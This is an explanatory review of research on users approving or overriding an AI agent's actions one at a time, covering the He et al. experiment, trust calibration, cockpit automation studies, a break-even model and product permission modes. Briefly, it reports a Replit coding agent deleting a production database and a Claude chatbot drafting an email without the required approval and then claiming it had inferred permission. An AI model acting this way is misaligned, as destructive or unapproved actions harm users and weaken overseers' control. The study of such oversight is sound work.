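# Approving or overriding an AI agent's actions one at a time: effects on user trust and on the performance of user and agent together

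## How a user approves or overrides an agent's actions, and how the results are measured

An AI agent is a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) that works on a task by choosing and calling tools over several steps. A tool might search for flights, send an email, edit a file or run a command on the user's computer. An action, or tool call, is one use of a tool with specific inputs. In fully automated execution, the agent carries out all its actions without stopping for the user to decide on them. In per-action approval, the agent shows each intended action and waits until the user approves, corrects, replaces or denies it. An override replaces the agent's action with one the user specifies.

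Per-action approval is appealing because agents make mistakes, and a person who sees an action before it happens can stop it. Whether people do stop the bad actions is a separate question, as is whether they learn when to trust the agent. A user can have plenty of control over an agent and still misjudge its work, or get a bad result, such as the wrong plane ticket, despite judging the work accurately.

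### One booking, step by step

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, published the full plans and actions of an agent that they built for everyday chores, and one of those chores is a return flight. The user has an important meeting next Wednesday and asks for a morning flight from London to Amsterdam tomorrow, then a flight back tomorrow night. (A human travel agent might ask why the flights are tomorrow if the meeting is next Wednesday. The plan contains no such question, and the researchers count it as correct, so their yardstick is the request as written.)

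The agent is of the plan-then-execute kind: it first writes a step-by-step plan and then turns each step into an action. For the Amsterdam trip the plan has four main steps, each with sub-steps that hold the details a tool will need, such as cities, date and passenger name. Execution then runs as a cycle:

1. The agent reads the first step and produces an intended action, here a call to a flight-search tool with the parameters London, Amsterdam, tomorrow, morning.
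2. The tool runs and returns a result, the available flights.
3. The agent reads the second step and produces the next action, a call to a booking tool with a flight number and a travel class (economy).
4. The cycle repeats for the return leg, with an evening search and a second booking.

That makes four actions: two searches and two bookings. The tools were simulated, and the model was GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far less capable than the models in current agents. Many agents also revise their plan as they go instead of fixing it at the start. He and colleagues argue that planning and execution are general enough stages for their findings to carry over to such agents. This is plausible for the cycle itself but less certain for the error rates.

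### Where the user can step in

Users can first intervene at the planning stage. In the interface that He and colleagues built, users could add, delete, reword or split steps before anything ran. Splitting mattered because the agent turned each main step into exactly one action, so a step that described two actions could lose one of them.

The user then sees the agent's intended action and three buttons. "Proceed" approves the action. "Feedback" lets the user write a comment, after which the agent proposes a new action with the same three buttons. "Specify Action" lets the user override the agent by picking a tool from a list and filling in its parameters, and the agent runs that action directly. For example, someone who wants to fly business class could approve the flight search, then either type "business class" as feedback on the proposed booking or fill in the booking form themselves.

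After an action has run, a user who dislikes the result can give feedback and have the agent try the step again. This is harmless for a search, but repeating a booking may leave the user with two tickets.

A user can also supervise an agent without approval prompts, by setting limits beforehand, watching the agent and stopping it when something looks wrong, or checking only the final result. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found all three methods in use, with the amount of scrutiny depending on trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action. Under fully automated execution, the user can only set limits beforehand and check the final result. For example, the user sends a request and later finds two booking confirmations.

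### Why the order of actions matters

An agent's wrong action changes what its later actions start from, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does no further damage until somebody acts on it. Suppose the first search for the Amsterdam trip uses the wrong date, and the booking action takes its flight number from that search. The booking prompt will look correct because the flight exists and the number matches, so only a user who goes back and checks the date will notice the error.

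In three of the other tasks that He and colleagues used, an early fault shows up in different ways. In one, the user wants to pay off a credit card and gives only its last five digits. The plan leaves out the step of looking up the full number, so the balance check, the payment of 12,000 dollars and the query about upcoming bills all use "12345" where the tools need sixteen digits. Adding the missing step to the plan fixes all three actions, while rewording an action fixes only that action.

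In another example, the user wants a television repaired. The plan's last step is to tell the user the reservation number, but the agent has no tool for that, so it books the same repair a second time. An approval prompt before this last action would give the user a fair chance of catching the duplicate.

The third is a particular problem for per-action approval, because an approval prompt can only display an action that the agent intends to take. The user asks for two currency trades, buying euros and selling dollars. The plan puts both into a single main step, and the agent buys the euros but never sells the dollars. Each action it proposes is fine, so a user who checks every prompt carefully may still not notice that the dollar sale is missing.

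If an action is easy to undo, checking the result afterwards may work nearly as well as approving it beforehand, but the approval prompt is the user's last chance to stop an action that can't be undone. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, cite a July 2025 incident in which a coding agent from Replit deleted a production database (the live data of a running service). They trace it to a configuration that gave the agent write access to live systems during development work. Practitioners seem well aware of the distinction. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues questions every deletion request, prefers to do justified deletions by hand, and keeps backups and a version history so that mistakes stay recoverable.

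### Trust, reliance and the result

To measure what approval does, researchers need to keep several things apart that everyday language runs together.

Trust is the user's stated belief that the agent or its result is correct. Reliance is whether the user accepts, changes or rejects the agent's output. The two usually go together, but a user may say that they trust the agent and still retype a booking because they will be held responsible for it. Over-reliance means accepting output that is wrong or worse than the user's own, and under-reliance means rejecting output that is better.

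Calibrated trust means trusting results that are correct and distrusting results that are wrong. He and colleagues measured it by asking, for each task, whether the user trusted the execution process to provide a correct outcome, yes or no, and comparing the answer with what had happened:

$$CT_e = \mathbb{I}(\text{trust} = \text{yes},\ ACC_e = 1) + \mathbb{I}(\text{trust} = \text{no},\ ACC_e = 0)$$

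Each $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if both conditions in its brackets hold and 0 otherwise, and $ACC_e$ (execution accuracy) equals 1 if the execution result was right. A user therefore scores 1 for a task if their belief matches the result and 0 otherwise, and the average over many tasks is the share of tasks where the two match.

They scored trust in the plan the same way, except that only a plan marked 5 out of 5 counted as correct. A plan marked 4 covers everything the user asked for but lacks a detail or gets one wrong. The threshold is strict because a user who trusts such a plan counts as miscalibrated, even if they would have supplied the detail during execution.

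Team performance is how often the user and agent together reach the correct result, regardless of how the user feels about it. One measure is execution accuracy, which allows harmless extra actions, such as a second flight search. He et al. also recorded a stricter score, which requires the exact sequence of actions in a reference solution.

This made-up example shows how these measures can differ. A user books 100 trips with an agent under fully automated execution, then another 100 with per-action approval. In each set, 60 trips are booked correctly. Each cell gives the number of trips under automation, then under approval.

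| | Result right (60 trips) | Result wrong (40 trips) |
|---|---|---|
| **User trusts it** | Calibrated: 45, then 55 | Misplaced trust: 10, then 30 |
| **User distrusts it** | Needless distrust: 15, then 5 | Calibrated: 30, then 10 |

Trust rises from 55 trips to 85. Calibration falls from 75 (45 plus 30) to 65 (55 plus 10), because most of the results users newly trusted were wrong. Team performance stays at 60. Researchers who only asked users how much they trusted the agent would count this as a success.

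Well-calibrated trust does not guarantee good results. Suppose a user looks at the finished bookings, trusts exactly the 60 good ones and distrusts exactly the 40 bad ones. Calibration is perfect, but 40 trips are still wrong. The distrust helps only if the user has it before the agent acts, or if someone can cancel the ticket. Conversely, a user who corrects every error but believes none of the results would score 100 on team performance and 0 on calibration. He and colleagues make a related point about AI advice, citing an experiment by Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues (2020) in which better-calibrated trust was not enough to improve joint decisions. For that, the user also has to know something that the AI does not.

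### Approval settings in current agents

Most commercial agents let users choose how often to be asked for approval. Wang and colleagues examined 21 production systems as of April 2026 and found approval prompts during the run in 15, limits on what the agent can reach in 16, and standing policies in 14, so most systems combined at least two of these controls. Five settings account for most of the available options. The examples come from two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, as described in *Choose a permission mode* and *Agent approvals & security*, respectively.

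| Setting | When the user decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | Before each action that changes something | Claude Code's Manual mode, which asks before most file edits, commands and network access |
| Allow for the session | Once, at the first such action | File edits in Claude Code, until the session ends |
| Standing rules | In advance, or from a prompt, for later sessions too | Claude Code's allow, ask and deny rules |
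| Automated reviewer | When a rule forces a prompt, or the agent stops to ask after a refusal | Claude Code's auto mode; Codex's auto-review |
| No prompts | Almost never during the run | Claude Code's bypass mode; Codex's full-access mode |

An automated reviewer is a model that decides for each action whether it may run, must be blocked or must go to the user.

In an example from Anthropic, Claude Code's prompt shows a one-line description ("Run the test suite"), the command, and four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this form; yes, and switch to auto mode; no. Two of the three yes answers reduce the number of later prompts. None of the four matches the "Specify Action" button of He and colleagues. A user who wants a different command can attach a comment to the "no", but the model receives it as the reason for the denial and carries on from there, so in practice the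 comment is feedback rather than an override.

Automated review has recently changed from an option to the default in Claude Code. Anthropic said in November 2026 that newer versions start interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code in auto mode on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations under its health-privacy configuration. A user who wants to approve each action in these sessions now has to opt in. Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations. Auto mode seems to conflict with the claim by Wang and colleagues that no deployed system relies on a language model alone to judge whether an action is safe, although users' own ask and deny rules still apply.

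According to OpenAI's mid-2026 documentation, Codex by default works freely inside the project folder and asks the user before it edits files elsewhere or uses the network. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that when automated review is switched on, a second agent, instead of the user, reviews these requests but no other actions. After a refusal, the main agent must find a safer approach or stop and ask the user. The user can approve a refused action for one retry, but the second agent also reviews the retry and may refuse it again.

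Users had cruder choices outside coding when Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval of every action that needed a permission, and users could not grant it in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser. The Claude chatbot had a setting named "Needs approval", but with that setting on, it once created an email draft without asking and, when questioned, claimed to have inferred permission from the request. The name of a setting was therefore not a reliable guide to how much the user could decide, though the companies may have changed these controls since.

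"Ask every time" also means something slightly different in a product than in the laboratory. The agent studied by He and colleagues paused before every action, including searches, whereas Claude Code's Manual mode lets it read files without a prompt. For the Amsterdam trip, a similar rule would let the agent run both searches without asking and stop it only at the two bookings, instead of at all four actions.

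## What theory predicts: when a human check on each step helps and when it harms

Asking the user to approve two of the Amsterdam agent's actions instead of four is an improvement only if the two extra prompts did no good. A user who checks a booking may approve a bad one, but may also cancel or change a good one. Whether prompts improve results therefore depends on how often the agent errs, how often the user notices, and how often the user makes a good action worse. Psychologists and human-factors researchers (who study how people work with machines) examined these questions long before AI agents existed, mostly with forecasting formulas and aircraft.

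### Why people want to be able to change things

The best-known argument for giving users control comes from research on algorithm aversion, people's tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if its mistakes are smaller than their own. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. They asked people to predict high school students' ranks on a standardised maths test, using nine facts about each student. A statistical model could make the predictions instead. Participants learned that the model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average, and they earned a larger bonus for more accurate forecasts.

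In the first experiment, with 288 people, only 32% of those who couldn't change the model's forecasts chose them over their own. The share was 76% among people who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could overrule the model on 10 of the 20 students. In the second experiment, with 816 people online, 47% chose the model without adjustment and 70% with it. The size of the permitted adjustment made little difference, with 71% choosing the model when the limit was 10 percentiles, 71% when it was 5, and 68% when it was 2. Two percentiles can't do much for a forecast that is typically off by 17.5, so people seem to have wanted some say in the result without caring much how large it was.

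People who could adjust the model also forecast more accurately, because they were more willing to use it rather than because their adjustments were good. Most of the people who couldn't adjust it used their own forecasts, which were worse. Approval prompts may likewise improve results by persuading people to use an agent for a task they would otherwise do by hand, such as booking a flight. This benefit disappears if the agent would otherwise run fully automatically.

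The third experiment, with 818 people, is closer to the comparison with automation. For the first ten forecasts, participants were randomly assigned to one of three conditions: they had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, or could adjust them freely. People who could adjust freely were more satisfied than those who had to use the model unchanged, but they made significantly larger errors. The difference was small, about one cent of bonus. With the 10-percentile limit, accuracy did not differ detectably from the model's own. Dietvorst and colleagues concede that participants often made the forecasts worse, but argue that this may be acceptable if people would otherwise abandon the model.

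Participants then chose a method for ten more forecasts. Of those who had been able to adjust the model, 30% chose to use it without adjustments, compared with 12% of those who had used it unchanged. Having some control may therefore make people more willing to give it up, which would be a reason to show approval prompts to new users even if the prompts catch few errors. The extra trust was justified here because the model beat most people. But a user might come to trust a bad agent in the same way, since the mechanism doesn't depend on the model being accurate.

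In this second round, people who could make only limited adjustments did better than people who could make unlimited ones, because they stayed closer to the model. By analogy, letting users write any action from scratch gives them the most room both to correct an agent's work and to make it worse.

These results don't transfer directly to agents, though. The participants had the same nine facts as the model, so they could add only their own judgment. A user booking a trip knows things the agent doesn't, such as which airport is closer to home. Dietvorst and colleagues say that large adjustments may increase accuracy when the forecaster has important information that the algorithm lacks.

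People are not always averse to algorithms, either. In earlier experiments by the same three researchers, most participants who had not yet seen how the algorithm performed chose it, and Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. A user who has never seen an agent fail may not need the reassurance of an approval prompt.

### What the user still does

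*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) proposes a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It divides work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each stage to a different level. For the flight to Amsterdam, the stages are finding the available flights, comparing them, picking one and buying the ticket. At a low level of automation in the choosing stage, the machine might list several flights. At a higher level, it might pick one and wait for the user's approval, and at a higher level still, it might go ahead unless the user objects.

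Under per-action approval, the agent compares the options and chooses one, and the user comes in just before the purchase. The user therefore has to judge the choice without having made the comparison that would make it easy to judge. For example, the prompt may show only a flight number and a travel class, so the user may not realize that the cheap flight lands at midnight, which they would have known if they had compared the flights themselves. Parasuraman and colleagues make the general point that automation changes the work people do as well as reducing it.

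Experiments in fields such as aviation and process control have tended to find that more automation improves results while the machine works, but worsens them when it fails and people have to take over. The losses seem most likely when the machine chooses the action, as agents do, rather than only analysing information. However, "failure" in these experiments often means a complete breakdown, after which the operator does the job by hand. An agent that books the wrong date has not visibly broken down, so its error may be harder to notice.

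Some specialists also doubt that the framework predicts much outside the laboratory. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and they want the field to move away from constrained, artificial situations. The stages are still useful for describing what an approval prompt leaves to the user, but are a weak basis for predicting how many errors the user will catch.

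Two related habits could make that number low. Complacency means checking a machine too little because it usually works. Automation bias means accepting a machine's output instead of looking for oneself. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reports that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Many people do something else while an agent works. An approval prompt then interrupts the other task, and the quickest way to return to it is to approve the action.

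### Consent and exception in the cockpit

Pilots have worked with something similar to per-action approval for decades. Under management by consent, the automation cannot act until the pilot explicitly agrees, while under management by exception, it can act on its own and the pilot steps in if something looks wrong.

*Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found a strong preference for management by consent, in which pilots approve the automation's actions. The reason they cited most was control. High time pressure, high workload and less critical tasks shifted their preference towards management by exception.

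Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested how well consent works by having 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Every descent contained a conflict. In some, the instruction had incompatible goals, and in others, the automation implemented the instruction inappropriately. The pilots often failed to detect the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so failed to stop the proposed action. They were particularly bad at detecting implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss them when the automation did more than they expected.

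This last result is a warning for anyone who relies on approval prompts to stop overreach, meaning actions that go beyond the user's task. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) gives an example from the flight management computer, which holds the planned route. When the pilot changes the landing runway, some of these computers delete the altitude limits the pilot entered earlier. That is sensible if the new runway means landing from the opposite direction, but wrong if it is parallel to the old one. Pilots tend to check that the change they asked for has happened, but they often don't look for the deletion because they don't expect it. Similarly, a user who asked for a flight may confirm the date and the city and never notice that the agent has also bought insurance.

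Putting the necessary information on the screen doesn't solve this by itself. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. In another study, pilots using a complex flight-planning aid often followed its risky suggestions when it hadn't accounted for where bad weather was heading. They were free to refuse, but the aid's reasoning was too complex for them to assess. Olson expects people in this position either to accept the machine's actions blindly or to interfere with correct ones.

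A second reviewer may help less than expected. Olson reports that the second pilot in a crew catches relatively few errors because both pilots understand the aircraft and its surroundings in similar ways. A colleague who sees only the same approval prompt as the user would have much the same problem.

Airline pilots have more training than most people who use agents, and more to lose from a mistake. But a pilot in descent has seconds to decide, while a person checking an agent's flight booking can usually take a few minutes. So the cockpit results are better evidence of what kinds of error people miss than of how often they will miss them.

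Management by exception avoids the approval prompts but makes it hard to know when to intervene. A supervisor who steps in early has little evidence that anything is wrong, but waiting for more may leave too little time to fix it. Dekker and Woods explored this dilemma in air traffic control, with working controllers, pilots and dispatchers, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*. The user of an AI agent faces the same dilemma when the agent buys a ticket two seconds after finding it, and a milder one when the task pauses naturally between actions.

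### When the pair does worse than its better member

Even a careful user may not improve on a good agent. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by a modest margin of about 0.23 standard deviations. But it did better than people alone, much as forecasters in the algorithm-aversion experiments did better when they used the model.

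Results varied widely around this average. Combining people and AI tended to help where the people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. This makes sense if people have trouble telling which of the AI's answers are wrong. They then replace some good answers along with the bad ones, and the weaker they are at the task, the more these replacements hurt performance.

The losses occurred in tasks where people made decisions, and results were better in tasks where they created something, such as text. Approving an action is a decision, so the losses seem more relevant here. But the experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023 and mostly tested AI advice on separate judgments, and none involved anything like a chain of bookings. Users who know their own wishes will also judge some steps better than the agent, however capable it is.

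### A break-even point for checking

A small model illustrates when checking should help. Its values are made up, and it does not come from any of these studies.

Suppose the agent is right on a step with probability $p$. If the step is wrong, the user notices and fixes it with probability $d$. If the step is right, the user spoils it with probability $f$, for example by replacing a good flight with one on the wrong day. Rejecting a good action counts as spoiling it only if the step ends up wrong, so a needless "no" followed by the same booking costs time but does no damage. The chance that a step ends up right after the check is

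$$A = p(1-f) + (1-p)d$$

The first part covers right steps that the user leaves right, and the second covers wrong steps that the user fixes. Under fully automated execution the chance is simply $p$. Checking helps if $A$ is larger than $p$, which means

$$(1-p)d > pf \quad\text{or}\quad f < \frac{(1-p)d}{p}$$

The check helps only if the user fixes more steps than they spoil. Complacency and automation bias lower $d$, while distrust of a sound agent and overconfidence in one's own corrections raise $f$.

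An agent that is right 95% of the time gets 50 of every 1,000 steps wrong. A user who fixes 40% of those errors corrects 20 steps. If the user also makes 1% of the 950 right steps wrong, that adds about 10 errors, so checking still helps. At 3%, it adds about 29 errors, and checking does more harm than good.

Small differences per step compound over a long task. The table gives the chance that all ten steps are right, assuming $d$ is 40% at every step and the steps are independent.

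| Agent right on each step ($p$) | Full automation | Checking, $f$ = 1% | Checking, $f$ = 3% | Break-even $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 25% | 21% | 10% |
| 95% | 60% | 67% | 55% | 2.1% |
| 99% | 90% | 85% | 70% | 0.4% |

With the weakest agent, one user more than doubles the success rate and the other nearly doubles it. With the best agent, both users lower it, although they are as attentive as before, because there are now very few errors to fix and just as many right steps to spoil. A user who spoils one step in a hundred does so too often to help an agent that errs only once in a hundred steps.

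The break-even $f$ may be lower than the last row shows, because a better agent's remaining errors are probably harder to spot. If $d$ falls to 20% for the 99% agent, the break-even $f$ falls to 0.2%.

### What moves the break-even point

In the model, errors are independent, but in practice one early mistake can ruin every step after it. Suppose the 95% agent gets every step right in 19 tasks out of 20, and in the other task a wrong date at the first step makes all ten steps wrong. Full automation now completes 95% of tasks instead of 60%. If the user has a single 40% chance of catching the date, and catching it repairs the whole task, checking can rescue at most two tasks in a hundred. The user still has ten chances to spoil each of the 95 good tasks, so the break-even $f$ drops from 2.1% to about 0.2%. Even if each of the ten prompts gave the user a new 40% chance of catching the date,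 and catching it late still saved the task, break-even would be only about 0.5%. When errors cluster, the user might do better to check the first step or the plan carefully and leave the rest alone.

The break-even $f$ is higher when a wrong action the user misses does more harm than a right action the user spoils. If it does ten times as much harm, the break-even $f$ is ten times as high. For the 99% agent, that raises it from 0.4% to about 4%, so the careful user's checks, which looked harmful in the table, now help.

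Irreversible actions are often of this kind. A user who wrongly blocks a deletion can still run it a minute later, so it makes sense to tolerate many false alarms. For actions that are easy to undo, the threshold moves down. If the user would have noticed and reversed half of the agent's errors afterwards anyway, the prompt deserves credit only for the other half, and the 2.1% for the 95% agent falls to about 1.1%. (This assumes that users don't catch their own mistakes later, which seems plausible if they think that they have just corrected something.)

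Counting the user's time also lowers the break-even $f$. With the 95% agent and $f$ at 1%, checking produces one extra right step for about every 95 prompts. At 20 seconds a prompt, that is about half an hour of checking per extra right step, which is worth the time if the error would have been a non-refundable ticket but not if it would have been a badly named file. If the user values the time for one prompt at a hundredth of a right step, the break-even $f$ falls from 2.1% to about 1.1%.

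Finally, attention may fall as prompts accumulate. If $d$ falls from 40% at the start of a session to 10% at the end, the break-even value of $f$ for the 95% agent falls from 2.1% to 0.5%, so a user who spoils 1% of right steps would help early on and do harm later. A very tired user may approve everything, which makes both $d$ and $f$ zero. The result is then the same as under full automation, except that the user has spent time on the prompts and may believe that the steps were checked.

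This favours asking for approval less often and choosing the steps well. Suppose the agent could identify steps on which it is right only 70% of the time, and asked for approval of those alone. With $d$ still at 40%, the break-even $f$ for these steps would be about 17%, so even a fairly error-prone user could improve the result. But the agent has to recognise its doubtful steps, and a step it gets wrong with full confidence would never reach the user.

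## Whether approving each action improved task results: the 248-person experiment

Measuring how often users catch an agent's errors and how often they spoil its good actions requires an experiment. One by He and colleagues tested 248 people with the agent that booked the Amsterdam flights. When users could not edit the agent's plan, approving each action made almost no difference on average, with 54% of tasks completed correctly under full automation and 53% with approval. When users could also edit the plan, approval seems to have helped, but mostly by bringing results back to about the level of full automation.

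### Four groups and six tasks

He and colleagues recruited participants from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and randomly assigned them to four groups. In two groups, the agent used its own plan, and its actions either ran automatically (63 people) or needed the user's approval (64). In the other two, the user could edit the plan first, and the actions again either ran automatically (61) or needed approval (60). The experiment therefore tested approval twice, once with the agent's own plan and once with a plan the user may have changed.

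Everyone did the same six tasks in random order: trading currency, paying off a credit card, booking a TV repair, setting alarms, booking the Amsterdam flights and planning a week in Japan. The researchers labelled the first three high-risk and the others low-risk, based on how risky nine people in a pilot study found them. But all three high-risk tasks came with a flawed plan and all three low-risk tasks with a correct one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of risk from the effect of a bad plan. The risks were also imaginary, since no money moved in the tasks. Participants earned £8.10 an hour plus 5 pence for each good plan and each correct result.

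He et al. recruited 347 people and excluded 99, nearly all of them for failing an attention check. This probably makes approval look slightly more effective than it is, since people who fail attention checks would presumably also miss errors in an approval prompt. They excluded four of the 99 because more than three of their six plans were low-quality. Only people who could edit plans could have met that criterion, because just one of the agent's own plans counted as low-quality.

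### What users saw and how often they stepped in

The trip to Japan is an example of how approval worked. The request lists seven places to visit, including Tokyo Disneyland and the deer park in Nara, which must be visited on 4 October. It also gives departure and return times and limits hotels to 10,000 yen a night. The plan has three steps: draw up itineraries, select one, and book hotels.

Users worked in a chat window that showed each action the agent intended to take on a card with "Proceed", "Feedback" and "Specify Action" buttons. At the second step of the Japan trip, the agent usually proposed route 1, although the right answer was route 2. A user who noticed the error could write a comment, or press "Specify Action", pick the selection tool from the list and enter route 2. A user who pressed "Proceed" would next see a card for booking hotels along the wrong route.

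The plan for the second step included asking the user to choose a route, but the agent turned this into an action in which it chose the route itself. Under full automation, the agent didn't consult the user about the route, and when approval was required, the approval card was the user's only chance to choose.

The screen didn't let users refuse an action without replacing it, since "Feedback" produced a new proposal and "Specify Action" required a replacement. Users also couldn't change the plan once execution had begun, and both limits matter for the results.

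Of the 124 people who approved actions, 114 changed the agent's proposal in at least one task, and 105 overrode at least one action. They used "Specify Action" 445 times and gave feedback 91 times before an action ran and 163 times afterwards. The agent's own plans contain 19 main steps across the six tasks, so these people must have seen about 2,350 cards and overridden nearly one in five, which suggests they weren't just clicking "Proceed" without looking.

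Participants also overrode an action almost five times as often as they commented on it in advance. They may have considered filling in a form more reliable than expecting GPT-3.5-turbo to understand a comment. Coding agents that offer only a "no" with a comment attached lack the control these participants used most, though a better model may make better use of the comment.

### Results by task

The table gives execution accuracy, the measure that allows harmless extra actions, for everyone in the four groups.

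| Task | Agent's plan, automatic actions | Agent's plan, approved actions | Edited plan, automatic actions | Edited plan, approved actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency trades | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| TV repair | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarms | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flights | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| **Average** | **54%** | **53%** | **47%** | **56%** |

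Approval significantly improved execution accuracy only on the Japan trip task. Accuracy rose from 6% to 23% with the agent's own plan, and by about as much with edited plans. Overall, roughly 6 of 124 people got the right trip without approval and 28 of 124 with it, a difference much too large to be due to chance.

Still, more than three-quarters of the people who saw the cards ended up with the wrong trip. A card that proposes route 1 contains no hint that route 1 is wrong. To find out, the user has to go back to the itineraries and compare them with the request, which contains eleven separate details by He and colleagues' count. Someone in a hurry will be tempted to assume that the agent has already done this.

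In the TV repair task, where the agent tended to book the same repair twice, approving each action changed the sequence of actions but did not improve the outcome. Strict accuracy, which requires the exact reference sequence, fell from 44% to 12%, while execution accuracy hardly changed, from 44% to 42%.

The lack of a plain refusal button probably explains much of this. A user who spotted the second booking couldn't skip it and could at best replace it with a harmless action, such as another search for repair shops. The result would then be right, but the sequence of actions would no longer match the reference. Still, more than half of the users finished with a wrong result, about the same share as when nobody checked. Either they mostly missed the duplicate booking, or they spoiled about as many results as they corrected.

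Approval could do nothing for the currency trades, because the plan put both into one step and the agent never got to the dollar sale. A user who realised that the sale was missing had no way to add a step for it. (A resourceful user might have used the retry button after the purchase to ask for the sale, but if anyone tried this, it didn't produce a result that counted as correct.)

People who could edit the plan could easily have fixed the problem by splitting the step in two. Only about one in nine of them completed both trades, though this was a significant improvement on zero. The rest overlooked the missing action, even though the tutorial had explained that each main step becomes a single action.

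The credit card results are hard to interpret. According to He and colleagues, the agent can't complete this task from its original plan, because the plan never looks up the full card number. Yet 78% of the fully automated runs count as correct, and the same 78% match the reference sequence exactly. Perhaps the scoring accepted the last five digits, or the agent often behaved differently from the example in the appendix. Either way, the drop from 78% to 72% with approval isn't good evidence about the effect of approving each action.

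In the two tasks that the agent did well by itself, results were slightly worse with approval. The share of people who ended with a correct result fell from 98% to 91% on the flight task and from 95% to 89% on the alarm task. On the flight task, about 1 person in 63 had a wrong result under automation, compared with 6 in 64 with approval. Neither drop is statistically significant, but the break-even model would predict such drops for an agent that leaves almost nothing to fix. With three or four actions per task, losses of this size correspond to users making about 2% of the agent's correct actions wrong.

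It isn't clear how participants introduced these errors. Some may have entered the wrong time or date in the override form. Others may have booked twice by pressing the retry button after a booking had worked.

### What the averages can and can't rule out

With the agent's own plan, results were 17 percentage points better with approval on the Japan trip but slightly worse on four of the other five tasks, so the average shows no gain. That average depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Approval would have looked useful if more tasks had contained errors like the wrong route, and harmful if more had been like the alarms task.

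The experiment also can't rule out a modest effect in either direction. He and colleagues recruited enough participants to detect a moderate difference, which is about 9 percentage points given how much people's scores varied. A rough calculation from the same variation suggests that, with the agent's own plan, the true effect of approval on these six tasks could be anywhere from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 6.

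With edited plans, approval raised accuracy from 47% to 56%, and the same calculation puts the gain between 2 and 15 points. That looks like more than chance, but He and colleagues report no separate test of this pair of groups, and a comparison picked from several after seeing the data can look promising by chance. Most of the gain came from the Japan trip and the TV repair.

The 56% average is the highest in the table, but it is only 2 points above full automation, and participants had to edit six plans and approve every action to reach it. He et al. paid them for an extra 10 minutes in a study meant to last 30. Many users would not think the gain worth the extra work when setting alarms, though they might for a large bank transfer.

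### Editing plans did more harm than approving actions

Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. They deleted steps 394 times, added steps 183 times and split steps 126 times. Average plan quality fell from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7 on the five-point scale. The drop is small but statistically significant, and most of it comes from plans that were already perfect before editing.

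Editing the plan hurt results most in the alarm task. With its own plan, the agent set 95% of alarms correctly when it ran automatically and 89% when users approved each action. With edited plans, these rates fell significantly, to 75% and 82%. The large number of deletions may explain the drop. The lower-level steps of a plan contain details that the agent copies into its actions, such as "Monday to Friday", but they can look unnecessary to a reader. One participant called the plan "far, far too detailed" and doubted that people need to see all of it.

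Approving an action has an advantage over editing a plan, because the card shows exactly what the agent is about to do. Someone who edits a plan has to guess what action the new wording will lead to. He and colleagues suggest showing the predicted action next to each step during editing, which would let users see the consequences of deleting something while they can still undo it.

### The filtered comparison

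To test the effect of approval, He and colleagues used the results in the table above, except for tasks in which the user's editing had made the plan worse. Excluding those tasks doesn't change the averages for the agent's own plan, 54% without approval and 53% with it, because nobody had edited that plan. The averages for edited plans become 50% without approval and 58% with it.

The aim was reasonable, because a ruined plan can hide the effect of what happens afterwards, but random assignment had already dealt with this problem. The two groups that edited plans should contain similar people and therefore a similar number of ruined plans, so comparing the whole groups gives a fair estimate of what approval adds.

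Filtering loses this guarantee because it removes people who failed because they were bad at editing plans, but keeps similar people in the other two groups. This biases any comparison between edited plans and the agent's own plans in favour of editing. The 58% average describes people who approved actions and had avoided damaging the plan, and a designer can't ensure that users avoid such damage by giving everyone an edit button.

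Filtering on plan quality could also remove part of approval's benefit from the comparison between the two editing groups, because approving actions may have helped people write better plans. Participants did six tasks in a row, so those who approved actions could see how the agent turned each step into an action and use this knowledge when they edited the next plan. Their alarm plans were better, with an average quality of 4.8 compared with 4.3 in the group whose actions ran automatically, though this difference may be due to chance.

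Filtering also removes the cases in which approval could have rescued a damaged plan. For edited alarm plans, whether approval looks helpful or harmful depends on which tasks are dropped. Approval leads automatic execution by 82% to 75% in the full results, but trails it by 88% to 94% after filtering.

Weighting the six tasks equally changes the filtered figures for edited plans from 50% to 53% without approval and from 58% to 59% with it. The difference probably arises because, after filtering, someone who spoiled the plan for an easy task has an average based on the harder ones. With equal weighting, people who edited plans without spoiling them and then let the actions run without approval did about as well as people who never edited the plan.

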